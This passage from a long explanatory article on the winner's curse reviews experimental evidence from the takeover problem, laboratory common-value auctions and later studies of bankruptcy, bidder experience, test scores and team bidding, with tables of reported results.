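| 75 | 75% | 56.25 | −18.75 | −14.06 |
| 100 | 100% | 75 | −25 | −25 |

Many people instead believe that any price between 50 and 75 should benefit both sides, because the company is worth 50 to the seller on average and therefore 75 to the buyer. By this reasoning, at a price of 60 the seller would gain 10 and the buyer 15. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) reports that buyers typically gave this explanation in experiments that asked them to write down their reasoning.

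Both averages are correct, but they cover all possible companies, including those worth more than 60 to the seller, who would reject an offer of 60. The companies a buyer can get for 60 are worth an average of 30 to the seller and 45 to the buyer.

The argument would be sound if the seller also had to decide before learning the outcome. A seller who expected the company to be worth 50 would then accept 60 every time, and the buyer would gain 15 on average. Samuelson and Bazerman suggest that people simplify the problem by acting as if the seller had the same information as they do, even though they have been told otherwise in the instructions.

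### Three versions and how people bid

The working paper describes two other versions of the task. In one, the company is equally likely to be worth 30 or 60 to the seller, and is worth 30 or 130 respectively to the buyer. An offer between 30 and 60 is accepted only when the company is worth 30, so it loses money. An offer of 60 is accepted in both cases and earns an average of 20, because the company is worth an average of 80 to the buyer. A buyer who ignores the seller's information would choose a price between the company's average value to the seller, 45, and its average value to the buyer, 80. That price might be 60, the best offer, so a correct offer in this version does not show that the buyer reasoned correctly.

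In another version, V again ranges from 0 to 100, but the company is worth V + 30 to the buyer. The expected payoff is b(60 − b)/200, which peaks at 4.5 when the offer is 30. The naive argument suggests offering between 50 and 80, which is too high, but only offers above 60 lose money on average. Later researchers mostly used the version with the 50% increase, in which following the naive argument always produces an expected loss.

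Thaler reports that Samuelson and Bazerman gave that version of the takeover problem to 123 people without financial incentives and to 66 with money at stake. In both groups, over 90% made a positive offer and most offered between 50 and 75. Those with money at stake offered only somewhat less, so lack of motivation is unlikely to be the main cause of these offers.

People still gave much the same answers 25 years later. Min Jae-hyung reports in a 2014 book on decision-making that 240 business students at Sogang University in Seoul tried the problem in September 2009, with five minutes to solve it. Only 28 offered zero, while 119 offered between 50 and 75.

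This concentration of offers is more informative than the high share of positive ones. If people had been confused and chosen at random, they should have spread their offers over the range from 0 to 150. Instead, about half of the Korean students and most of the original participants chose prices in the interval implied by the naive argument.

The buyers' mistake benefits sellers and increases the total gains from trade. The company is always worth more to the buyer than to the seller, so every sale creates value, but a rational buyer offers zero and almost no sales take place. When a buyer offers 60, the seller gains 18 on average and the buyer loses 9, for a combined gain of 9. Samuelson and Bazerman found that, because of this mistake, people reached more agreements than they would have in equilibrium. They also ran versions in which the seller named the price, and found that sellers did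 not take full advantage of knowing the company's value.

### Twenty rounds with feedback

Economists often expect such mistakes to disappear with practice. Ball, Bazerman and Carroll tested this in *An evaluation of learning in the bilateral winner's curse* (1991) by having people repeat the task. In a 1987 version of the work that Thaler describes, 69 MBA students at Northwestern University played 20 rounds on a computer for money. After each round, they learned the company's true value, whether the seller had accepted and how much they had gained or lost.

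Only five of the 69 (7%) had learned to offer a dollar or less by the end, and they began doing so in the eighth round on average. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average offer rose slightly in the last few rounds.

The feedback did contain evidence that something was wrong. A buyer who offers 60 makes a profit only if V is above 40, because the company must be worth more than 60 after the 50% increase. In 20 rounds, this buyer can expect about eight refusals, eight losses averaging 30 and four profits averaging 15, for a total loss of about 180. Few buyers would finish ahead.

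Buyers have a much harder time learning from these results what to do instead. Suppose a buyer offers 60 for ten rounds and 50 for another ten. The lower offer is better by 2.75 a round on average, but chance typically makes the averages of two such sets of rounds differ by about three times that amount. Charness and Levin show that the rules don't make it obvious why a slightly lower offer is better, either. Raising an offer from 59 to 60 gains 30 if the company is worth exactly 60, and costs an extra dollar if it is worth less. The second case is much more likely, but a buyer has to weigh the two to see that the higher offer is worse.

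Refusals may even have encouraged higher offers. If a buyer offers 60 and then learns that the company was worth 90 to the seller, the buyer can work out that an offer of 90 would have earned 45 in that round. But a buyer who offers 90 every round loses an average of 20.25 a round. Such reasoning would fit the rise in offers near the end, but the results don't show whether buyers thought this way.

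In a simplified version of the takeover problem, a moderately high offer makes money as often as it loses it. Cooper and Sutter argue in *Endogenous role assignment and team performance* that buyers are unlikely to learn the best offer from such feedback unless they recognise the adverse selection.

Ball and colleagues also let people play both buyer and seller. A seller has to turn down offers for good companies and accept them for bad ones, so playing this role ought to make the buyer's difficulty easier to see, but it did not eliminate the winner's curse either. One possible reason is that the seller's decision is so easy. As Cooper and Sutter note, sellers already know the company's value and only have to accept any offer above it. They can do this perfectly without thinking about which companies the buyer will end up with.

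These results weaken Kagel and Levin's objection that the jar experiment tested only beginners. They do not fully answer it, because 20 rounds is a short time to learn from such variable outcomes, and the takeover problem is a different task from an auction.

### Adverse selection without rival bidders

Bidders in a common-value auction may bid too much because they misjudge how their rivals will bid, because they enjoy beating them, or because they understand that winning suggests they overestimated the item's value but cannot calculate how much to lower their bids.

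The takeover problem removes most of these complications. The buyer has no rivals and knows the seller's rule from the instructions, so does not have to predict how anyone will behave. The buyer also has no signal to interpret and knows how likely each value is. Attitudes to risk make little difference, since the best offer is zero whether the buyer dislikes risk or cares only about average profit.

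Adverse selection remains, because the buyer can infer from an acceptance that V is no higher than the offer, much as the winner of an auction can infer that the other bidders had lower signals. Charness and Levin call overcoming this problem "the key difficulty" of the task, despite its simplicity.

The task has a weakness as a measure of how many people make the error, because the best offer is zero and any mistake therefore produces an offer that is too high. Charness and Levin suggest that some participants may also bid above zero out of boredom, since offering zero amounts to not taking part. A small positive offer is therefore weak evidence of the winner's curse. Boredom is a less convincing explanation for offers between 50 and 75, because a buyer who just wanted to take part could have offered 5 at an expected loss of about six cents.

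The original results also don't show why people neglect adverse selection. Samuelson and Bazerman thought that buyers failed to consider what the seller knew. Cursed equilibrium, a formal model based on a similar idea, predicts offers of at most 37.5, but most people offered more. Buyers may instead have trouble working out what would be true if their offer succeeded, whether or not its success depends on another person's decision. Either difficulty could lead them to use the average value of all companies, so the offers alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

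## Laboratory auctions with controlled signals, 1986 to 1996

In 1986, Kagel and Levin reported auctions in which a computer drew the item's value at random and gave each bidder a signal. Because the experimenters knew exactly what everyone knew when bidding, they could calculate what rational bidders would have done with the same information. The earlier jar experiment also had rival bidders, but it had no equilibrium bid to compare theirs with. The takeover problem had a correct answer but didn't involve rivals.

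### How the auctions worked

The design follows the standard model, in which each signal lies within e of the value. The experimenters varied e between auctions and always told the bidders what it was.

Participants started with a cash balance, usually about $10 according to Thaler. The experimenters added profits to this balance and subtracted losses, and anyone whose balance fell below zero had to stop bidding. They often recruited more people than they needed and had some sit out each auction, so they could keep the number of active bidders constant after a bankruptcy. Participants who did not go bankrupt received their final balance in cash.

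Before playing for money, participants saw examples of how signals spread around a value and played a few practice auctions. After every auction they saw all the bids, the signal behind each bid, the true value and the winner's profit. An oil company gets much worse feedback, since it may wait years to find out what a tract holds and never sees its rivals' estimates.

The experimenters also told each bidder the lowest and highest values the item could have, given their signal. For most signals, the lowest possible value is x − e, which is almost exactly the equilibrium bid. Participants could therefore bid well without knowing any auction theory, and they could never lose money by bidding x − e. But a bidder who takes a signal of x at face value must think that bid is too low to have much chance of winning.

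Since the experimenters knew every signal, they could also calculate what the winner would have earned if everyone had made the equilibrium bid. Comparing this figure with the actual profit largely removes the effect of lucky or unlucky draws.

### Beginners

In *First-Price Common Value Auctions*, Kagel, Levin and colleagues (1989) studied people with no previous experience. Their results cover the first nine auctions for money in each of 11 sessions, after two or three practice rounds. Winners lost an average of $2.57 per auction, whereas equilibrium bids would have earned them $1.90. They made a profit in only 17 of the 99 auctions. Winners lost money on average in ten of the sessions and made an average of 32 cents per auction in the other. About 41% of the participants went bankrupt before their session ended.

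A few very high bids had strongly affected the average loss on the jars. In these auctions, overbidding was common. About 82% of winning bids and 59% of all bids were above the break-even line, which is the item's expected value if the bidder's signal is the highest. Many losing bidders had therefore made the same mistake as the winners, but avoided a loss because their signals were lower.

The bidder with the highest signal won only 60% of the auctions. That bidder would always have won if everyone had subtracted the same amount from their signal, so bidders must have differed in how much they shaded their bids. Winners therefore tended to have high signals and to have shaded too little. The break-even line allows only for the high signals, so a careful bidder might have to bid somewhat below it to make money against such rivals.

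Average profits later became positive as people gained experience and the worst overbidders went bankrupt. But profits remained far below the equilibrium level, and Kagel and colleagues found that a sizable minority of bids still exceeded the break-even point.

### Small and large groups

All participants in the 1986 study had taken part in at least one earlier first-price experiment of this kind. Kagel and Levin compared auctions with three or four bidders to auctions with six or seven (one series of the larger auctions sometimes had only five). In three series, the same people bid in groups of both sizes. The table gives the winner's average profit per auction in dollars.

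| | Small groups: actual | Small groups: equilibrium | Large groups: actual | Large groups: equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All auctions | 4.32 | 7.48 | −0.54 | 4.82 |
| Series 3 | 7.53 | 6.51 | −2.92 | 3.64 |
| Series 7 | 5.83 | 8.56 | 1.89 | 4.70 |
| Series 8 | 1.70 | 6.38 | −2.74 | 5.03 |

Thaler gives slightly different averages for the large groups, a loss of 88 cents against a predicted profit of $4.68.

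The small groups earned 58% of the equilibrium profit. Only 19% of their winning bids were above the break-even line, compared with 54% in the large groups. Profits fell by $4.86 as rivals were added, whereas in equilibrium they would have fallen by $2.66. The most likely reason is that people bid more when they had more rivals, which Kagel and Levin confirmed with regressions on individual bids.

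Bids that rise with the number of rivals indicate that bidders are treating their signals as private values. The participants behaved as if they understood the competition for the item but not what winning implied about its value. Kagel and Levin likewise concluded that experienced bidders responded to strategic considerations but not to "item valuation considerations".

Participants typically bid in small groups first, so they had more practice before joining the large ones. Kagel and Levin infer that people had learned how much to bid against two or three rivals without learning why, so they could not adjust when that number changed. Series 7 is an exception, since its profits fell by almost exactly the predicted amount.

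Cox and colleagues objected that the 1986 paper had not tested whether winning bids were significantly above the break-even line. They ran three kinds of test and generally found no significant winner's curse in either small or large groups. They conceded "some limited evidence" of one in the large groups but thought Kagel and Levin had greatly overstated it.

This objection applies to the claim that winners lost money. The average loss of 54 cents in the large groups is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. But the same winners earned $5.36 less than they would have in equilibrium, which is more than eight times that standard error. Auctions among the same few people are not independent, so this ratio exaggerates the precision, but the shortfall is still much better established than the loss.

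Later work by Cox with Dinkin and Swarthout (2001) also found that the number of bidders matters, though the winner's curse began in larger groups. EconPort, an economics teaching site, reports on its page *Students / Subjects* that they found no serious winner's curse with three to eight experienced bidders but a significant one with twelve potential bidders.

### Second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, unlike a first-price one, equilibrium bids fall clearly as rivals are added. Kagel and colleagues found in their 1995 study that bids did not fall, and took this as a clear sign that people did not appreciate the adverse selection in winning. Thaler reports that in an earlier version of the work, small groups earned 52.8% of the equilibrium profit, while large groups lost $2.15 per auction when they should have gained $3.95.

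Bidders who always subtract the same amount from their signals would get much the same results as those in the experiment. Suppose that e is 12 and everyone bids x − 4.5, where x is the bidder's signal. With four bidders, the winner earns 2.1 on average, or 58% of the equilibrium profit. With seven, the winner loses 1.5 on average, which is 58% of the equilibrium profit of 2.6. In the experiment, the loss was 54% of the equilibrium profit.

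These bidders know that they should bid substantially less than their signals. If all seven had bid their signals, the winner would have lost 6.0. But they don't seem to know that the size of the reduction should depend on how many others are bidding. This is hard to explain as miscalculation, since people who understood the correction but miscalculated it should at least have changed their bids in the right direction when the number of bidders changed.

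### Announcing the lowest signal

In another part of the 1986 experiment, Kagel and Levin announced the lowest signal to everyone before the bidding. The effect on bids depends on how people had interpreted their own signals.

In the earlier example, the item is worth 100, e = 12, and the four signals are at their average values of 92.8, 97.6, 102.4 and 107.2. A rational bidder, who conditions on winning, subtracts 7.2 from their own signal if there is no announcement. If the lowest signal is announced, they instead use the midpoint between it and their own. A naive bidder first takes their own signal at face value, and can then average it with the announced one. The table shows how both kinds of bidder would revise their estimates.

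| Signal | Rational estimate before | Rational estimate after | Naive estimate before | Naive estimate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97.6 | 90.4 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 95.2 |
| 102.4 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 102.4 | 97.6 |
| 107.2 | 100 | 100 | 107.2 | 100 |

When the lowest signal is announced, the two rational bidders in the middle raise their estimates of the item's value, and so raise their bids. They had assumed that their own signals were the highest of four, and the lowest signal is closer to theirs than they would have expected in that case. The bidder with the highest signal has no reason to change their estimate, but has to bid more because the others do. In equilibrium, the announcement halves the winner's profit, and the seller receives the difference.

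The announcement is bad news for naive bidders, especially the one with the highest signal, who was about to win at too high a price. They lower their bids, so the seller earns less. Their estimates now match the rational bidders', even though they have learned nothing about adverse selection.

In the small groups, the announcement raised the seller's revenue, but only by 38% of the amount Kagel and Levin had predicted. In the large groups, revenue fell by $1.79 per auction, although they had predicted an increase of $1.78. The detailed results for the large groups suggest that overestimation caused this fall, because whether revenue rose depended on whether the winner's curse had occurred in the corresponding auction without an announcement.

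This is better evidence about the cause of overbidding than the losses alone. Someone who understands what winning implies might still bid too much because they enjoy winning. If every bidder would pay an extra $3 for that pleasure, they would bid $3 more with or without the announcement, so the announcement would still increase revenue by the usual amount. Revenue would fall only if bidders had overestimated the item's value and then corrected their estimates. Kagel and Levin also credit a separate experiment by Holt and Sherman (1994) with ruling out the thrill of winning as the cause of the winner's curse.

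The predicted increase of $1.78 was based on a mistake. Kagel and Levin had assumed that the bidder with the lowest signal would bid that signal, which gives an expected profit of zero. Cox and colleagues showed that if the others followed the supposed equilibrium, this bidder could make money by bidding higher, so it was not an equilibrium. With e = 12, the expected gain from the bid they used as a counterexample is only about 10 cents with four bidders and less than half a cent with seven. But a small gain for one bidder does not guarantee that the true equilibrium is close to the supposed one.

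Kagel and Levin accepted the correction and reported that the right calculation predicts an even larger increase in revenue, which would make the decrease in the large groups harder to reconcile with equilibrium bidding. Cox and colleagues recommend announcing an extra, randomly drawn signal instead of the lowest one. The extra signal leaves all the bidders in the same position, whereas announcing the lowest signal tells everyone exactly what one of them knows. The 38% figure depends on the faulty benchmark and should be treated with caution, but the fall in revenue in the large groups was observed directly and doesn't depend on any equilibrium calculation. Kagel and colleagues also found that bidders in their second-price auctions responded to public information in the wrong direction.

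Kagel and Levin used the result to explain a puzzle about oil leases. Mead and his colleagues had calculated that companies without a neighbouring lease earned higher returns on drainage tracts than on wildcat tracts, even though they were bidding against better-informed neighbours on the drainage tracts. Kagel and Levin suggested that news of a discovery next door had corrected the companies' overestimates, much as the announcement had in the laboratory. They also mentioned that companies may have accepted lower returns on wildcat tracts because finding oil on one would give them private information about the tracts around it. The puzzle may not exist, however, since Hendricks and Porter estimated that companies without a neighbouring lease made roughly zero profit on drainage tracts, less than the average for wildcat tracts.

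### Ascending auctions

Bidders with low signals should quit an ascending auction first, so their exits can reveal those signals without any announcement. In *Revenue Effects and Information Processing in English Common Value Auctions*, Levin, Kagel and Richard (1996) tested whether bidders used this information.

The table compares these ascending auctions with first-price auctions, giving average dollar amounts per auction with the equilibrium prediction in brackets. Any extra profit for the winner comes out of the seller's revenue, so the change in revenue equals winners' profit in the first-price auctions minus their profit in the ascending ones, apart from rounding.

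| Bidders | e | Profit, first-price | Profit, ascending | Change in revenue from using an ascending auction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 beginners | 6 | −2.13 (2.76) | −0.58 (1.23) | −1.54 (1.54) |
| 7 beginners | 6 | −3.85 (0.99) | −1.87 (0.89) | −1.98 (0.10) |
| 4 beginners | 12 | −1.32 (5.01) | −0.78 (2.25) | −0.54 (2.76) |
| 7 beginners | 12 | −3.75 (2.76) | −1.80 (1.68) | −1.95 (1.08) |
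| 4 beginners | 24 | 1.20 (9.83) | 0.11 (1.73) | 1.09 (8.10) |
| 4 very experienced | 18 | 3.37 (6.77) | 1.16 (2.82) | 2.21 (3.96) |
| 7 very experienced | 18 | 0.76 (3.86) | 1.01 (1.01) | −0.25 (2.85) |
| 4 very experienced | 30 | 8.45 (11.27) | 7.25 (8.29) | 1.20 (2.98) |

In equilibrium, the seller should earn more from an ascending auction in all five cases, but with beginners the seller earned less in four of them. As with the announcement, this happened because information that corrects overestimates lowers the price. The ascending auctions reduced the winners' losses but did not eliminate them when e was 6 or 12.

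People with low signals may not have quit when they should, which would have made the information less reliable. Kagel and Levin describe extra, unpublished sessions with six beginners and e = 12. Winners lost $1.55 on average in an ordinary ascending auction but gained $1.56 when the experimenters announced the lowest signal beforehand. The difference was only weakly significant, but it fits this explanation.

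Among very experienced bidders, the ascending auction raised more revenue than the first-price auction when there were four bidders, significantly so when e was 18, but made almost no difference when there were seven. Winners in the seven-bidder first-price auctions still earned only a fifth of the equilibrium profit, so they were still overestimating the item's value, which the extra information in an ascending auction could correct. Winners in the seven-bidder ascending auctions earned exactly the predicted $1.01.

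The first-price results complicate the conclusion from 1986 that people bid more when they have more rivals. In a first-price auction, profit falls short of equilibrium profit by the amount that the winning bid exceeds the equilibrium winning bid. For beginners with e = 12, this amount was $6.33 with four bidders and $6.51 with seven. With e = 6, it was $4.89 and $4.84. For very experienced bidders, it was $3.40 and $3.10. Winning bids in these auctions were therefore too high by about the same amount whatever the size of the group. Larger groups lost more because their equilibrium profit was smaller, so it offset less of the overbidding.

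This is closer to the fixed subtraction that would explain the second-price results than to the rising bids of 1986. Across the experiments, people shade too little and do not shade more when extra rivals require it. The results are less consistent on whether extra rivals make people shade less. This makes the second-price auctions a better test of whether people understand adverse selection, since even an unchanged bid is a mistake in those auctions.

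Levin and colleagues also examined how people in ascending auctions decided when to quit. In equilibrium, a bidder quits at the midpoint between their own signal and the lowest signal, and ignores the prices at which any other bidders quit. The participants' decisions fitted a simpler rule better, in which bidders average their own signal with the signals of everyone who has already quit.

With the average signals from the earlier example, the two rules give the same price. The winner pays the price at which the person with a signal of 102.4 quits. In equilibrium, this is halfway between 92.8 and 102.4, or 97.6. Under the averaging rule, it is the average of 92.8, 97.6 and 102.4, which is also 97.6. The averaging rule works because a bidder averages in only the signals of people who have quit, which tend to be lower than those of people still bidding. This gives about the right correction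 for winning, even if the bidder has never thought about what winning implies.

People can therefore do well in an ascending auction without understanding adverse selection, so experienced bidders' better results there do not show that they had learned to condition on winning. The two rules agree closely because the signals in these experiments were evenly spread around the value. Kagel and Levin leave open whether people would keep averaging if the signals were distributed differently and averaging lost them money.

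## Objections about bankruptcy, experience and ability, 1989 to 2007

Bidders in the early laboratory auctions may have lost money for reasons other than failing to allow for what winning implies about the item's value. The experimenters had supplied the money they lost, and most of the bidders were students with little practice. Experienced bidders did better, but not necessarily because they had learned, since many of the worst bidders had gone bankrupt and left.

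### Bidders with little to lose

Participants who went bankrupt did not have to pay what they owed. In a comment on the 1986 study, Hansen and Lott (1991) argued that this limit on losses could make overbidding rational.

Suppose an item is equally likely to be worth $80 or $120. Whatever the item is worth, a bid of $90 wins half the time and a bid of $98 always wins. The table shows the average result of each bid for people who can lose no more than their balance.

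| Balance | Bid of $90 | Bid of $98 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $18 or more | $5.00 | $2.00 |
| $12 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $10 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| Nothing | $7.50 | $11.00 |

A bidder who has to cover every loss should bid $90, but one with no money left should bid $98 because they would not have to pay the possible loss of $18. A balance above $12, only two-thirds of that loss, is enough to remove the incentive to overbid.

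Kagel and Levin replied that nearly all their bidders had enough money to remove the incentive. They simulated auctions with four or seven bidders and e = $30, and found that a bidder with a balance of $4.50 could not gain by departing from the equilibrium bid. Of their 50 bidders, 48 always had at least that much.

The standard model shows why such a small balance is enough. Suppose three of four bidders bid $30 below their signals. If the fourth bids only $20 below, they will win more often but earn $10 less on each item they would have won anyway. These two effects almost cancel out, which leaves the new risk of losing up to $10. The higher bid reduces the fourth bidder's expected profit of $3 per auction by 84 cents if they must cover all losses, by 59 cents if they have a balance of $4.50, and by one cent if they have nothing. In this model, overbidding costs a bidder with an empty balance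 almost nothing, but they also have little to gain from it.

Kagel and Levin also argued that limited liability should lead to more aggressive bidding in small groups than in large ones, the opposite of what they had found in 1986. This point is weaker than it looked at the time, because winning bids in some later auctions were too high by about the same amount in small and large groups. Their reply also applies less well to beginners, about two-fifths of whom went bankrupt. Still, beginners had to lose most of their money before they had any reason to gamble, so limited liability can't explain why they started losing.

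### Removing the limit on losses

Lind and Plott also worried that removing bankrupt bidders could leave a group more prone to the winner's curse, because people who have just lost money may be the most likely to bid carefully next time. They repeated the experiment at the California Institute of Technology in a way that kept almost everyone solvent. They used seven bidders and set e at $30, conditions that Kagel and Levin's work suggested would make the curse severe.

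Participants agreed to work off any debts at $10 an hour. They also took part in a second auction at the same time, which gave them another source of income. Only one person had to work, for about an hour, to cover a debt of $8.

In the first ten auctions of the two experiments with buyers, winners lost an average of $7.90 in one experiment and $8.31 in the other. In the remaining auctions they made average profits of $4.57 and $3.12, roughly a quarter of the equilibrium profit. If the winner's curse means an average loss, it had disappeared by then, but winners still earned far less than they could have.

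Lind and Plott also ran three experiments with sellers, in which nobody could go bankrupt. Each seller owned an identical item of unknown value and named a price for it. The seller who asked the least sold their item at that price, while the others received the item's value. Sellers with low signals tended to ask too little, so the winner's curse meant selling an item for less than it was worth. In two of the three experiments, winners did worse on average than if they had kept the item. In one of these, they sold too cheaply in five of the first ten auctions and eight of the last ten. But the average loss was only a cent or two, so people had little reason to improve.

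The mistake was widespread. Of Lind and Plott's 35 individual bidding records, 27 included at least one loss. Seven people appear twice in the records because they took part in two experiments. But most bidders were not completely naive. On average, buyers bid about $22.70 below their signals. The equilibrium reduction is $30, while someone who understands the competition but overlooks that the winner tends to have the highest signal would bid about $8.60 below. The break-even reduction is $22.50, so the average reduction was almost exactly enough to avoid losing money. The winners tend to be people who reduce their bids by less than that, which helps explain how they could lose money when the average bid was close to break-even.

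Cox and colleagues tested the effect of limited liability by giving people a new balance before every auction, large enough to cover bids well above their signals. If Hansen and Lott were right, this should have lowered bids. Kagel and Levin report that it made no significant difference across all the data and raised bids in a narrower comparison of experienced bidders. One possible reason is that people in ordinary experiments are careful because bankruptcy would end their chance to earn money later. Another is that Cox and colleagues paid for only a few of the auctions with large balances, so people may have taken those auctions less seriously.

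Theories based on limited liability have also poorly predicted how bidders respond to different auction formats. In *Keeping Out Trojan Horses*, Onderstal and van der Veen (2011) predicted that bidders with limited liability would bid less aggressively in an English auction than in a first-price auction, but their data strongly rejected this.

### Construction executives and card dealers

Students might overbid because they have never bid for a living. Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, therefore compared students with executives from the commercial construction industry. Participants offered to supply an item whose cost was unknown but the same for everyone. The lowest bid won, as in the executives' own work, so the winner was likely to be someone who had underestimated the cost. Kagel and Levin report that the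 executives suffered from the winner's curse as much as the students did.

Construction firms nevertheless survive constant competitive bidding, and Dyer and Kagel (1996) examined how in *Bidding in Common Value Auctions*. They found that the industry lets contractors escape some bids that turn out to be too low, for example by withdrawing a bid that contains an arithmetical error. Experienced contractors have also learned to judge the costs of particular kinds of job, but they could not use this knowledge in the laboratory, where they were given only a number. Firms' costs also differ, so the lowest bidder may simply be the firm that can do the work most cheaply.

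Firms can therefore do well without their executives understanding adverse selection. But a construction contract differs from the laboratory auction in all these ways at once, so the comparison can't show how much each difference matters.

Harrison and List (2008) studied familiarity more directly in *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments*. They recruited people at sports-card shows according to their role in that market. Experienced traders avoided the winner's curse when they bid in a familiar role, but not when they bid in an unfamiliar one. This fits Dyer and Kagel's account and suggests that what professionals have learned is tied to the situations in which they learned it. Professionals who make this mistake in an experiment therefore may not make it at work.

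### Learning or dropping out

People who return for a second experiment usually bid better than beginners, partly because some have learned and partly because those who did badly the first time are less likely to come back. In *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects in Common Value Auction Experiments*, Casari, Ham and Kagel (2006) separated these two causes by changing who went bankrupt and who returned.

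At Ohio State University, 251 students were recruited for a session of 30 first-price auctions and, about a week later, a session of 36. Each auction had six active bidders, and each bidder's estimate of the item's value could be wrong by up to $15 (e). A bidder had to bid $10.71 below their estimate to break even on average, and the equilibrium bid was about $15 below it.

A control group started with the usual $10, and 46% of them went bankrupt in the first session. Other students, chosen at random, started with $15 and had an even chance of receiving another 50 cents after each auction. Only 20% of these students went bankrupt, so their results show more clearly how people learn when they can keep bidding.

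The researchers also varied the reward for coming back. One group received a $20 attendance fee and half of their first-session earnings only if they completed the second session. In this group 96% returned, compared with 60% of the control group.

Winners lost an average of $2.47 per auction in the first week and gained 75 cents in the second, while equilibrium bids would have earned about $4.25 in either week. The next table shows how much of the improvement came from learning. It gives estimates, in dollars, of how far below their signals students bid. The figures are for students with middling test scores who were not studying economics, business, science or engineering.

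| | Start of week 1 | End of week 1 | Start of week 2 | End of week 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women, few dropouts | 3.92 | 10.42 | 11.71 | 12.72 |
| Women, many dropouts | 6.37 | 8.44 | 11.80 | 11.53 |
| Men, few dropouts | 11.20 | 12.76 | 11.86 | 12.19 |
| Men, many dropouts | 9.82 | 10.02 | 11.52 | 11.28 |

Women increased their shading by $6.50 during the first session when few people dropped out, but the apparent increase was only $2.08 when many did. The women who bid worst at first had the most to learn, but without enough money they went bankrupt before they could learn. So Lind and Plott were right to worry about sending bankrupt participants away.

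Between the two sessions, dropouts had the opposite effect. Women seemed to increase their shading by $3.35 where many people dropped out, but by only $1.29 where few did. Casari and colleagues conclude that selection accounts for a little over 60% of the apparent learning between sessions for women, and at least 75% for men. Where few people dropped out, men shaded slightly less at the start of the second week than at the end of the first, so selection may account for all of their apparent improvement. These shares are uncertain because most of the estimates in the table have standard errors of about 50 cents to a dollar.

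Earlier experiments had therefore underestimated how much people learn within a session and overestimated how much they learn between sessions. Casari and colleagues found no sign of selection bias when they used the usual statistical corrections. They detected it only because they had assigned money and incentives at random.

Much of the students' learning seems to have come from losses. Among those who had not yet gone bankrupt, students who had more often held the highest signal, and so had more often risked winning at too high a price, were less likely to go bankrupt later. The risk also fell with the number of auctions a student had taken part in.

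The randomly assigned starting balances also test limited liability. Students who started with $15 bid only about 53 cents less in the first auction than those who started with $10. This effect is far too small to explain the overbidding by the women in the first row of the table, who began almost $7 short of the break-even reduction. Bidders with more cash also bid less in private-value auctions, which suggests that even this small effect has little to do with limited liability.

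### Who overbids

Casari and colleagues obtained students' scores on the SAT and ACT, the American college entrance tests, from the university. In any given auction, the odds of going bankrupt were about 3.5 times as high for students who had scored below the national median as for those between the median and the top 5%. In the second week, the low scorers still shaded their bids by about $3.90 less than the middle group, and so bid above the break-even line.

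Very high scores made less difference. Students in the top 5% were somewhat less likely to go bankrupt, but their bids did not differ significantly from the middle group's in either week. The combined score predicted results more consistently than the mathematical or verbal score alone, so Casari and colleagues suspect that good bidding depends on general comprehension rather than a particular skill. The evidence about low scorers is limited because they made up only 9% of the sample, about 22 people.

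The sample was also more able than the university's students as a whole, with 20% in the top 5% nationally, compared with 5% across the university. If low scores do lead to overbidding, laboratory results may understate how common it is in the wider population.

Economics and business students initially shaded their bids by almost $3 less than comparable students in other subjects, and by over $2 less in the second week. First-year students showed the same pattern as those further into their degrees, so the courses probably aren't the cause. Casari and colleagues suggest that people who choose these subjects tend to be more aggressive in business settings. They also mention that an MBA student in an earlier experiment went bankrupt in the fifth auction, despite having asked on arrival whether the experiment was the one about the winner's curse.

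The researchers had not expected the difference between men and women, which remained after they controlled for test scores and degree subject. Risk aversion can't explain it, since bidding above the break-even line is risky and unprofitable. Charness and Levin found a similar difference in the takeover problem. Casari and colleagues suggest that women may have had less experience of strategic competition, but they did not test this. The difference had disappeared by the second week.

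### Teams

Companies often leave large bids to teams, whose members might notice each other's mistakes. Sutter, Kocher and Strauß (2007), in *Individuals and teams in UMTS-license auctions*, compared individuals with teams of three in an experiment at the University of Innsbruck based on Britain's 2000 auction of mobile phone licences. Four bidders competed for two licences in each of 15 ascending auctions, bidding in rounds. A licence's value had a large common part and a smaller private part, and bidders received a signal about the common part.

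Each group of four teams faced the same values and signals as a group of four individuals, and every team member earned as much as an individual would have for the same result. Teams paid an average of 1,247 points for a licence, compared with 1,193 for individuals. Teams' last bids exceeded their estimate of the licence's value 36% of the time, compared with 26% for individuals. Both differences were statistically significant.

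Sutter and colleagues conclude that teams suffered from the winner's curse more often than individuals. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that teams paid more. Teams lost money in 28% of cases and individuals in 19%, but the difference was not significant, and there was no equilibrium bid from which to calculate how much either should have earned. Losses did not become less common with practice. Between the first five auctions and the last five, the share of cases with a loss rose from 28% to 35% for teams and from 15% to 22% for individuals.

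The teams may also have overbid for a different reason from the bidders in earlier experiments. Sutter and colleagues noticed that teams talked much more about how to win than about what to pay, and many seemed to prefer a small expected profit to dropping out with nothing. This suggests that competitiveness raised their bids, whether or not they also misjudged what winning implied. Sutter and colleagues knew of only one other comparison of teams and individuals, in which Cox and Hayne (2006) found that teams in common-value auctions suffered more from the winner's curse when they had more information.

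### What carries over

Experienced bidders do respond correctly to some changes in an auction. Kagel and Levin ran first-price auctions in which everyone knew that one bidder, the insider, had been told the item's exact value. Beginners still suffered from the winner's curse despite knowing this. When the bidders were experienced, the seller earned more with an insider than without one, as the theory for these auctions predicts.

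Other changes bring the winner's curse back, as when experienced bidders moved from small groups to large ones in the 1986 study. Kagel and Levin also report that experience in English auctions doesn't help in sealed-bid auctions. They conclude that learning depends on context and doesn't easily carry over, even to similar auctions.

One would expect this if people learn mainly from losses. Suppose that e is $12 and four people have each learned to bid $9 below their signals in a first-price auction. The winner earns $1.80 on average, so they have little reason to think anything is wrong. One of them could do better by subtracting the full $12, but would gain only about 17 cents per auction, which is hard to notice when single auctions can bring gains or losses of several dollars. If three more people join and bid in the same way, the winner's average profit falls to zero. Someone who had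 learned to subtract $12 would not need to change, but people who are making a profit against three rivals have little reason to learn to subtract that much.

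## Models of mistaken inference and tests of bidders' beliefs

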